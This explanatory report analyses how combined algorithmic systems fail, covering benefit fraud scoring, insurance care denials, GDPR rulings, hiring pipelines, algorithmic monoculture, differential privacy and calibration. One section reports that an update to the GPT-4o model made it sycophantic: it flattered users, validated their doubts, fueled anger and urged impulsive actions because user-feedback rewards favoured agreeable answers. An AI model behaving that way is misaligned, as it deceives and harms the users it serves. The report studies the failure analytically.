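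One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data-protection authority found this use unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Some parents therefore faced more checks than others for a reason unrelated to their claims.

The recovery rules, not the checks themselves, created the large debts. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the whole benefit back. For example, a family that received €9,000 and had to pay €1,000 itself would owe the state the full €9,000 if it could document only €800 of its share. The authority also refused normal repayment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence, so a missing receipt could lead to years of poverty.

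Many families reached this point without the model, so even a perfectly fair risk score would not have helped them. In 2017, for example, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families whose payments the authority had stopped because a special team suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

For years, appeals failed to catch these mistakes. Parents often did not know which document was missing, and some received case files with most of the text blacked out. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. It then ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following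 month. By then the scandal had affected tens of thousands of parents.

The model and the recovery rules caused different parts of the harm. Without the model, different people would have been checked, and probably fewer checks would have been made on people without Dutch nationality. The family in the example would have faced a modest bill under a proportionate recovery rule, however it was selected. In the formula for setting a threshold, the actual recovery rule raised the harm of flagging an honest family by thousands of euros, but the score and its use stayed the same.

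### The nH Predict lawsuit

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay. In an ongoing lawsuit in the United States, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealthcare used these estimates to cut off care for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance program for older Americans. The insurer's sister company naviHealth runs the tool, which compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

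The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter, a critic of the industry, writes that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the companies admit the fractures, that there were appeals, and that they did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but they deny liability.

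The central dispute is over who or what makes the coverage decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the company maintains that only medical directors make them, while the plaintiffs allege that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the estimates. Potter reports from internal documents that naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so if the target applied to each patient, staff could not add even one day. If it applied to the average, they could give one patient five extra days only by taking about five days away from others. Either way, the estimate would largely determine how long people stayed, even if a medical director signed every decision.

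No court has yet found that this happened. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota left whether nH Predict determines coverage to a later stage of the case (*Order*, 2026). An earlier ruling dismissed several other claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and rest on a promise in the plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

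The accuracy of the estimates is therefore not the main legal question. The court ordered the company to hand over documents on the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the staff who recommend how much care to cover, but not the tool's source code or data. Those documents could show how much freedom the staff had. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, reports that the material will not be publicly available.

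The evidence of a wider effect comes from a Senate subcommittee. Axios (2024) reported that the subcommittee's majority staff found UnitedHealthcare denied a larger share of requests for care after hospital stays each year as it added automation. According to the court's order, *Refusal of Recovery* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) found that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. These findings fit the plaintiffs' account but can't establish it, because the company made other changes in the same years and naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care, which also provide care after hospital stays.

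News reports often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but only 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, patients appealed about two of every 1,000 denials, and nobody reviewed the other 998. This is the selective labels problem again, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

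Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers also don't show how many denials were wrong. Potter reports that in 2023 these insurers denied 3.2 million requests, patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. About a tenth of all denials were reversed, but the share that were wrong could be much higher. A reversal doesn't prove that the denial was a mistake either, because, as the health-policy research organization KFF points out, an insurer may reverse a denial early to avoid losing before an independent reviewer, which would hurt its plan's quality rating.

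The case is still far from a verdict. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that customers paid too much for plans that did not provide the promised review. On September 1, 2026, the court let the companies add the defense that a lawsuit can't challenge prices filed with a regulator. In its *Minute Entry* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to present their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had given the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected patients and had set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial.

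### When producing a score is itself a decision

How far a decision depended on a score also matters under European law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the person explicitly agrees. It must then provide safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

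Case C-634/21 arose after a bank received a woman's score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, and refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score, but it cited trade secrecy and gave only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

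The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted, the customer would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only the agency had, and the agency would owe her nothing under these rules.

The ruling makes the agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses almost everyone with a score below 90, while another accepts a third of those applicants after reading their payslips. The same score is probably a decision when the agency sends it to the first bank, but may not be when it goes to the second. The court did not say how heavily a customer must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling is a firm guide only for that kind of use.

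A second ruling, in case C-203/22 in February 2025, set out what the person can learn. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, including which of her data the check had used and how. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but a mathematical formula is not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

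An explanation of this kind would have helped Dutch parents and the civil servants who reviewed their files, but lawmakers have since moved to loosen parts of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Britain went further by changing its own version of the GDPR. A 2025 law generally allows automated decisions with safeguards and keeps the tighter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and organizations judging this must consider how far profiling shaped the result. A decision should therefore still count as solely automated if the clerk who signs it always follows the score.

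### The conditions for useful review

A reviewer first needs enough time to form an opinion independently of the score. Potter reports that plaintiffs in a separate lawsuit allege that the insurer Cigna let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one per second. If that is true, the doctors can't have read the files. Reviewers also need time to disagree with the score. In the example of the 40 files, they didn't have it, and three mistakes got through because of the schedule alone.

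The reviewer also needs information that the model lacks, such as what the Allegheny staff heard from callers. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it can catch a typing error but has little basis for a better prediction. The reviewer needs to know what the score predicts, too, because a doctor who believes a cost score measures illness may check it carefully and still leave out the patients it wrongly ranks low.

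Authority means being able to change the outcome without being penalized. Even a Dutch civil servant who fully understood a family's situation could not have reduced an all-or-nothing debt to €200 while the tax authority and the courts held that the law forbade it. For nH Predict, the documents on pay and discipline may show whether staff could depart from its predictions without penalty.

Even a reviewer with all of this sees only the cases that reach them. If staff check only the cases a model flags, nobody looks at the sick patients or fraudulent claims it misses, and the reviewers' own skills may fade. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized,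 so other changes may explain part of the drop.

An organization can test its reviewers by slipping files with known wrong scores into their normal work, then counting how many of those scores they correct and how many correct scores they overturn. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, but requiring a reviewer to be present does not measure how accurately they review scores.

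Proper review need not be expensive. If Michigan's unemployment agency had spent 20 minutes on each of the 53,633 cases its system flagged as fraud, the work would have taken about 18,000 hours, or roughly ten full-time employees for a year. Those employees would also have needed permission to disregard the agency's rule that spread earnings evenly over a quarter.

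## Why good components can make a bad system

A company can review every change to a system and still release a combination that behaves badly. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

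### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each answer, and their weights shape what the chatbot learns. One such update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

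Suppose the main signal rates a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two new signals each rate the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. If only one new signal is added, the frank answer still leads by 0.4 points. If both are added, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training makes flattery more common. Testing each new signal separately would not reveal this reversal.

The combined model then went through several reviews. Results were generally good on tests with fixed data, which covered areas such as math, coding and personality, but OpenAI later judged these tests neither broad nor deep enough to catch sycophancy. None of the tests it ran before release tracked sycophancy specifically. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, but a model can also flatter users who have no bad intent. In an A/B test, which compares versions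 of a product on real users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it.

Only the staff who tested the model by hand had doubts. Some said its behavior felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, which is much the same information as the new reward signal. If users reward flattery, a flattering model does well both in training and in the test.

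OpenAI's explanation is plausible but preliminary, since the company did not report what happened when it left out one change at a time. The thumbs signal alone may have caused most of the problem. In that case, the tests of individual changes were also flawed, because they made a harmful change look beneficial.

### Entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, 2015) describes a general form of this problem, which it calls entanglement and sums up as "changing anything changes everything". Suppose a payment company blocks every payment with a fraud score above 0.9, then replaces its fraud model with one that ranks payments more accurately but gives lower scores overall. Fewer payments now exceed 0.9, so more fraud gets through until somebody lowers the threshold.

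One model can also depend on another in ways that are harder to see. A team that needs slightly different predictions may train a second model to correct the first one's errors. If the first model's owners then fix those errors, the second model keeps correcting errors that no longer exist. Sculley and colleagues warned that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

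Retraining the models that depend on a changed model does not always fix the problems the change causes, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. They call a change a self-defeating improvement if the new version of a model does at least as well on its own test, but some downstream model does worse on its test even after developers retrain every downstream model on the new outputs. The tests and the downstream training methods stay the same.

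Training all the models together could prevent some of these cases, but it is often impractical. One model may belong to a cloud provider, another may need retraining every few hours, and a widely used model can have thousands of others that depend on it and have conflicting requirements.

### Three ways an improvement can backfire

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Let E be the error of the trained downstream model. Let E_type be the lowest error that any model of its type could reach with the same upstream outputs, and E_any the lowest error that a model of any type could reach with them. E_min is the lowest error possible without having to rely on those outputs. Then

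E − E_min = (E_any − E_min) + (E_type − E_any) + (E − E_type).

- The upstream error, E_any − E_min, grows when the new outputs lack information that the downstream model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would ruin its outputs for a model that identifies breeds.
- The downstream approximation error, E_type − E_any, grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better outputs. A model that can only draw a straight line between two classes may do worse if more accurate outputs put the boundary along a curve.
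- The downstream estimation error, E − E_type, grows when a good model of the right type exists but training fails to find it, for instance because the new outputs call for a more complicated rule and there are too few examples to learn it from.

Apart from chance variation in the tests, a self-defeating improvement has to increase at least one of these.

The team found such improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street, and a depth model estimates how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones, so a fixed formula can turn the shifts into a three-dimensional map. Separate detectors then use the map to find cars and pedestrians.

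Wu and colleagues trained one depth model to minimize errors in distance and another to minimize errors in the shift. When they tested both on the shift, the first model's average error was 1.28 and the second's was 1.21. They then retrained a car detector, Point-RCNN, on the second model's outputs. The detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding more cars with fewer false detections, dropped from 39.91 to 38.75.

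The drop probably came from the upstream error. Distance equals a constant divided by the shift. If the constant is 400, an object with a shift of 40 pixels is 10 meters away, and one with a shift of 8 pixels is 50 meters away. Underestimating the shift by one pixel misplaces the near object by about 26 centimeters and the far one by about 7 meters. The test counts both one-pixel errors equally. The second depth model did better within 20 meters but worse beyond that, and most of the cars were relatively far away.

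The explanation was different for pedestrians. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 meters, where the new depth model was better, but Point-RCNN still got much worse at finding them. Its training data included pedestrians at all distances, and the new model's noisier maps of distant people probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the drop in performance disappeared. The table gives the average precision for both detectors they tried.

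| Pedestrian detector and its training data | First depth model | Second depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, all distances | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Point-RCNN, within 20 meters | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet, all distances | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Frustum PointNet, within 20 meters | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The second depth model therefore contained useful information about nearby pedestrians that the detectors had not used. Point-RCNN still gained nothing overall, because its best score was 34.20 with the second depth model and 34.42 with the first.

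These results come from one dataset and older detectors, and the loss for cars was small. Better depth estimates can still help, since Point-RCNN scored 68.06 on cars when given the true shifts as input. The danger comes mostly from modest improvements that reduce some errors but increase others.

Improving one upstream model can also make the whole system worse if the model stops catching cases that the others miss. Suppose fraud model V catches the 80% of frauds that use forged documents, and a weaker model U catches only the other 20%, which use stolen identities. A downstream model that combines their flags catches every fraud. The owners of U then change it so that it also catches 80% of frauds, but these are the same forged-document frauds that V already catches. U now catches four times as many frauds on its own test, but the system misses the 20% that use stolen identities. Retraining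 the downstream model can't help, because neither U nor V now gives it any information about those frauds.

### Fairness that does not add up

Fairness can fail in combination too. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mostly use a definition called individual fairness, which requires similar people to have similar chances. If D(u, v) measures how different persons u and v are for a given task, from 0 to 1, then their chances of a positive decision, p_u and p_v, must satisfy

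|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

Equally qualified job seekers have a D of 0, so a fair job advertiser must give them the same chance of seeing its ad.

Suppose a job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for one space on a web page. Anna and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time. The seller bids for Anna 90% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Anna buys far more household goods. Both advertisers are fair by the standards of their own task. But if the seller wins whenever both bid, Anna sees the job ad only 8% of the time (0.1 × 0.8) and Ben 64% (0.8 × 0.8).

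Dwork and Ilvento proved that no rule for choosing between the bids can always prevent this problem. For any two tasks with nontrivial measures of similarity, some pair of fair classifiers, though not necessarily every pair, becomes unfair when the two compete. The effect also occurs in practice, and they cite research in which an ad meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because some groups' attention was in higher demand.

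They also give a simple remedy, RandomizeThenClassify. The platform first picks one of the tasks at random, with the same odds for everyone, and then runs only that task's classifier. With even odds, Anna and Ben would each see the job ad 40% of the time. The drawback is that the platform shows fewer ads. Ben would see an ad of either kind 50% of the time instead of 84%.

Correcting only the average for each group can hide the problem. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 50 of the women are new mothers, and the household-goods seller outbids the job advertiser for every new mother. The job ad reaches 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The job advertiser notices the gap and bids more for women, until its ad reaches all 50 women who are not new mothers. Half of each sex now sees the ad, but no new mother does. The advertiser may be unable to check for this, because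 the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

Repeated decisions on the same task can also widen a fair difference. Suppose one student has a 20% chance of admission at each college and another, slightly less qualified, has a 10% chance, and D is 0.1. Each college is fair to both. But if they apply to the same five colleges and the decisions are independent, their chances of getting in somewhere are 67% and 41%, a gap of 26 percentage points. With many more applications, both chances approach 100% and the gap shrinks toward zero.

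The gap can't widen if admission is likely enough. Suppose a group of colleges is fair in this combined sense and everyone has at least a 50% chance of getting into at least one of them. Adding another fair college that gives each applicant at least a 50% chance keeps the combined system fair, because differences in applicants' chances at the new college matter only when all the existing colleges reject them, and vice versa, which happens at most half of the time.

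### Hiring in stages

In many pipelines, one stage selects people for the next. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Kitchen and colleagues (2017) studied a company that first chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They measured fairness with a version of equal opportunity, which compares how often qualified people in each group succeed.

Under some conditions, the effects of the stages multiply. If qualified applicants from a minority get interviews at 80% of the majority's rate, and those interviewed get jobs at 80% of the majority's rate, they are hired at 64% of the majority's rate overall. Advantages multiply in the same way. In an example by Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the minority's success rate at either stage is tripled relative to the majority's, minority applicants get 0.5 of the two jobs on average.

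This calculation requires the interview stage to be fair to people who are qualified for the job. A résumé screener may instead be fair to people with good résumés. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified people. In the first group, 90 have a good résumé, but in the second only 60 do, because fewer got advice on writing one. The screener passes every good résumé, and the company hires half of the qualified people it interviews. Each stage treats both groups equally by its own standard, but the company hires 45 people from the first group and 30 from the second.

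A fair second stage can't always repair an unfair first one. If the screener lets through only one or two people from a minority, the company could hire all of them and the overall process could still be unfair.

Larger failures are possible when the second stage compares people with whoever else passed the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) proved that two fair stages can then produce arbitrarily unfair results. Suppose a company divides 40 equally good applicants into four teams of ten and hires one team by lottery, so each applicant has a 25% chance. A manager later promotes everyone hired if they are the first team, and nobody if they are another team. The manager treats all ten hired people alike, but members of the first team are certain of a promotion once hired, and the other 30 applicants have no chance of one.

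In a more realistic version, a company might pair each minority hire with a more experienced colleague from the majority, perhaps a mentor. If the company later promotes the best performer on each team, the minority hires will seldom be promoted, even though each had a fair chance of being hired and each promotion went to the strongest team member. An auditor who checked the hiring and the promotions separately would find nothing wrong.

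Auditing the whole pipeline as one unit would catch most such cases, but the company would have to repeat the audit whenever it changed its promotion rules. Dwork and colleagues instead design the first stage to stay fair under many possible second stages. This is easy if the second stage judges each person by a fixed standard and ignores the rest of the team, because any fair first stage will then work.

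When teammates can affect a person's score, the designers need to limit how much. One such limit is that if a similar person took someone's place on the team, the newcomer would get a similar score. For this case, the paper offers a selection method in which the company flips a weighted coin for each applicant, giving similar applicants similar weights. If too few people pass, it starts again. Otherwise, it draws the team at random from those who passed. Under mild conditions, similar people then have similar chances of ending up on similar teams. The people running the first stage need to know the limit but not the exact promotion rule, so the company can change that rule later.

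### Errors that add up and errors that coincide

Small error rates can add up to a large one even when no stage is unfair. Suppose an application for a bank account has to pass five automatic checks, each of which wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants. If the errors are independent, the share of honest applicants who fail at least one check is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

Each of the five teams can truthfully report that its check accepts 98% of honest people, but the bank turns away almost one in ten honest applicants because they must pass all five checks.

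If the checks all made their mistakes on the same people, the bank would lose only 2% of its honest applicants. Shared errors help here because one failed check is enough for a rejection, but they do harm when each check is supposed to catch what the others miss. Three filters that each miss 10% of dangerous messages together miss 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same messages.

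A job seeker needs only one offer, so one employer can make up for another's mistaken rejection. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of qualified applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use the same score with the same cut-off, they reject the same people, and 30% of qualified applicants can't get any of the ten jobs. An audit of a single employer would find a 30% rejection rate in both cases.

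Even a small overlap between employers' rejections causes most of this harm. Suppose every employer's model rejects the 5% of qualified applicants with unusual résumés and decides on the rest independently, so that each employer still rejects 30% in total. The correlation between two employers' decisions is only 0.12, but about 5% of applicants get no job, more than 8,000 times as many as if all the decisions were independent.

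In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed what happens when many employers use the same hiring algorithm. In their model, a shared algorithm can lead to worse hiring overall even though it is more accurate than each employer's own judgment. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, every employer does too, whereas if they judged separately, one of them might recognize the candidate's ability. Each employer may still be better off adopting the algorithm, so competition does not prevent this outcome.

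There is evidence that real models fail on the same inputs. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial services for classifying text, images and speech, and found that every available service failed on some of the same inputs. Later improvements to individual services rarely reduced the number of shared failures. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that training models on the same data reliably made their failures more alike.

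Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so using one to check another's work gives less protection than their separate error rates suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

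Monoculture may also benefit some applicants, though not qualified people whom the shared score wrongly rejects. When employers decide independently, people who can send out many applications have a large advantage, because each one is a new chance. In the example with ten employers, someone who applies to only two is shut out 9% of the time. Under a shared score, extra applications make no difference. Peng and Garg (2024) made this point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* and also found that successful applicants tend to get jobs they like better under a shared score.

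### Mobley v. Workday

A US lawsuit may show how much one company's tools affect the same applicants at many employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He sued in February 2023. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). The judge has rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed.

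Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025, the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, a step with a low legal threshold. More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, even from people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. She also let a claim go forward that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as gaps in employment (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

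In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Much of the dispute is about whether there is a single system to judge. Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, that each customer chooses whether to switch them on, and that employers make the decisions. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. If Workday is right, their rejections may have little in common. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing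 workforces, which Workday disputes. Models trained separately in this way could still share errors if those workforces reflected the same past biases.

The evidence made public so far does not settle how often employers reject the same applicants. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail anyway, so this comparison would reveal only a large effect. By the plaintiffs' figures, applicants sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At those average odds, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers by chance alone. Among millions of applicants, some will have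 a record like Mobley's without any shared score. A better test would compare how similar applicants fared when applying for similar jobs with and without the features, and check whether the same people failed repeatedly where the features were on.

### Different failures need different remedies

These cases fall into five groups, according to why sound parts failed to make a sound whole.

| Why the combination fails | Examples | What can help |
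|---|---|---|
| Small effects add up | Flattery in GPT-4o; five checks at a bank | Testing the combination and limiting the total error |
| A part's own test measures something its consumer doesn't need | Depth errors and distant cars; résumés and job skills | Weighting the test by the errors that matter to the consumer |
| The next part can't use an improvement | Detector trained on distant pedestrians | Changing the next part's design or training data |
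| One part determines what another part can choose, or whom it compares | Job ads that lose to household goods; promotions within teams | Choosing between tasks at random; judging people by a fixed standard |
| Parts that should back each other up share blind spots | Two fraud models that catch the same frauds; employers with one score | Using different data and methods, and measuring how often errors coincide |

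A real failure can belong to more than one group. In the GPT-4o update, the effects of the training changes may have added up, and the A/B test had the same blind spot as the new reward signal. The remedies can also conflict. A company that replaced its two fraud models with one excellent model would have fewer parts to keep compatible, but it would have nothing to catch the frauds that this model misses.

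## Properties that survive when models are combined

Some properties carry over from the parts of a system to the whole, and engineers can calculate in advance how much of a guarantee will remain after the parts are combined. The best-known example comes from data privacy, where an earlier safeguard failed when people combined data from different sources.

### Differential privacy

The earlier safeguard, k-anonymity, requires a published record's identifying details, such as age range and partial postcode, to match those of at least k − 1 other records. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, give the example of two hospitals that each publish patient records in this form. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and that she visited both. Four records from one hospital and six from the other fit her, but only one diagnosis,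 AIDS, appears in both sets. They also took two overlapping samples from each of two census datasets and anonymized each sample separately with k = 5. Among people who were in both samples, combining the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% in one dataset and about 60% in the other.

Differential privacy instead limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. Let M be a procedure that adds randomness to its output. It is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of outputs,

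P(M(D) is in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) is in S).

The number ε is called the privacy loss, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most 10.5% more likely.

*Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) illustrates the idea with a survey method from 1965. Each person privately flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. Someone with the sensitive trait says yes 75% of the time and someone without it 25% of the time, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers can still estimate how many people have the trait. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the estimate is about 300, because 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400.

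If everyone answers twice with new coins, a person with the trait says yes both times with probability 9/16, and a person without it with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, so the privacy loss has doubled. When several private releases use the same people's data, their privacy losses add up, a rule called basic composition. Ten releases, each with an ε of 0.1, have a total ε of at most 1, even if ten organizations made them without knowing of each other.

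The rule works because the definition covers every possible dataset and output, whereas an accuracy test covers only data like the test data. So another system can't create conditions where the guarantee fails. Later processing can't weaken the guarantee either, as long as it doesn't use the original data again.

Adding up the privacy losses can overstate the total. According to *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), the total for k releases grows only in proportion to √k if one accepts a small extra margin of error. For 10,000 releases with an ε of 0.01 each, the simple sum is 100, which gives almost no protection. With a margin of one in a million, a standard formula gives about 6.3.

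The guarantee of differential privacy is also narrow. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study links smoking to cancer. The study did not violate the smoker's privacy, because it would have reached the same conclusion without their data. Similarly, a fraud score can be differentially private and still wrongly flag honest people.

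### What calibration guarantees

Calibration is the simplest such property for scores. It lets a consumer who knows its own costs set the best threshold, using the earlier formula for benefit claims. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that this works even if the score is crude, as long as the consumer uses only the score to decide. The consumer's average cost will also match what the score implies. The score's developer doesn't need to know these costs, so consumers with different costs can use the same score.

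Scores can stay calibrated even when the highest one is picked, as in the model with 100 drafts once every score is halved. But a calibrated score can mislead someone who handles only part of the population. Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether patients will need a bed overnight after a minor procedure, and it gives 1,000 patients a score of 10%.

| Patients with a score of 10% | Number | Needed a bed | Actual rate |
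|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Other patients | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The score is calibrated overall. The kidney clinic, which treats only the 200 kidney patients, loses $1,000 when a reserved bed goes unused and $4,000 when it has to find one at short notice. It therefore reserves a bed only for patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, and none of its patients score that high. It expects 20 patients to need a bed, at a cost of $80,000, but 60 do, at a cost of $240,000. Reserving a bed for every patient would have cost $140,000.

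The repair changes the score to 30% for the kidney patients and 5% for the others. The clinic now reserves 200 beds and correctly predicts the cost of $140,000. The new score also helps an office that prepares admission papers in advance for everyone who scores above 7%, because the office now prepares 200 sets instead of 1,000.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned this repair into a general requirement. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. The groups can overlap, so the collection might include kidney patients, people over 70, and kidney patients over 70.

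A developer can make a model multicalibrated by searching for a group and a score level at which the predictions are wrong on average, correcting those predictions, and repeating the search. The process must end because each correction lowers the average squared error. In the example, the error falls from 0.09 to 0.08. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a developer can do this to an existing model with essentially no loss of accuracy.

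The groups have to be large enough to measure, and the model's inputs have to identify them. If the records don't show who lacks transport, nobody can calibrate the score for those patients. Multicalibration also doesn't correct for a poorly chosen label. A hospital score that predicts cost could be multicalibrated for every racial group, and so be right about their costs, but still understate Black patients' illness.

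Multicalibration takes a lot of data. With the best possible methods, halving the tolerated error requires about eight times as many cases. Until recently, the methods that achieved this rate produced partly random scores, so two identical patients could get different ones. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) showed that methods that produce fixed scores can achieve the same rate. Earlier methods for fixed scores needed about 64 times as many cases to halve the error.

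### One score for many consumers

Calibration is harder with more than two possible outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions, rounded to the nearest 10%, can produce 8,008 different forecasts. Checking each one separately would take an enormous number of patients.

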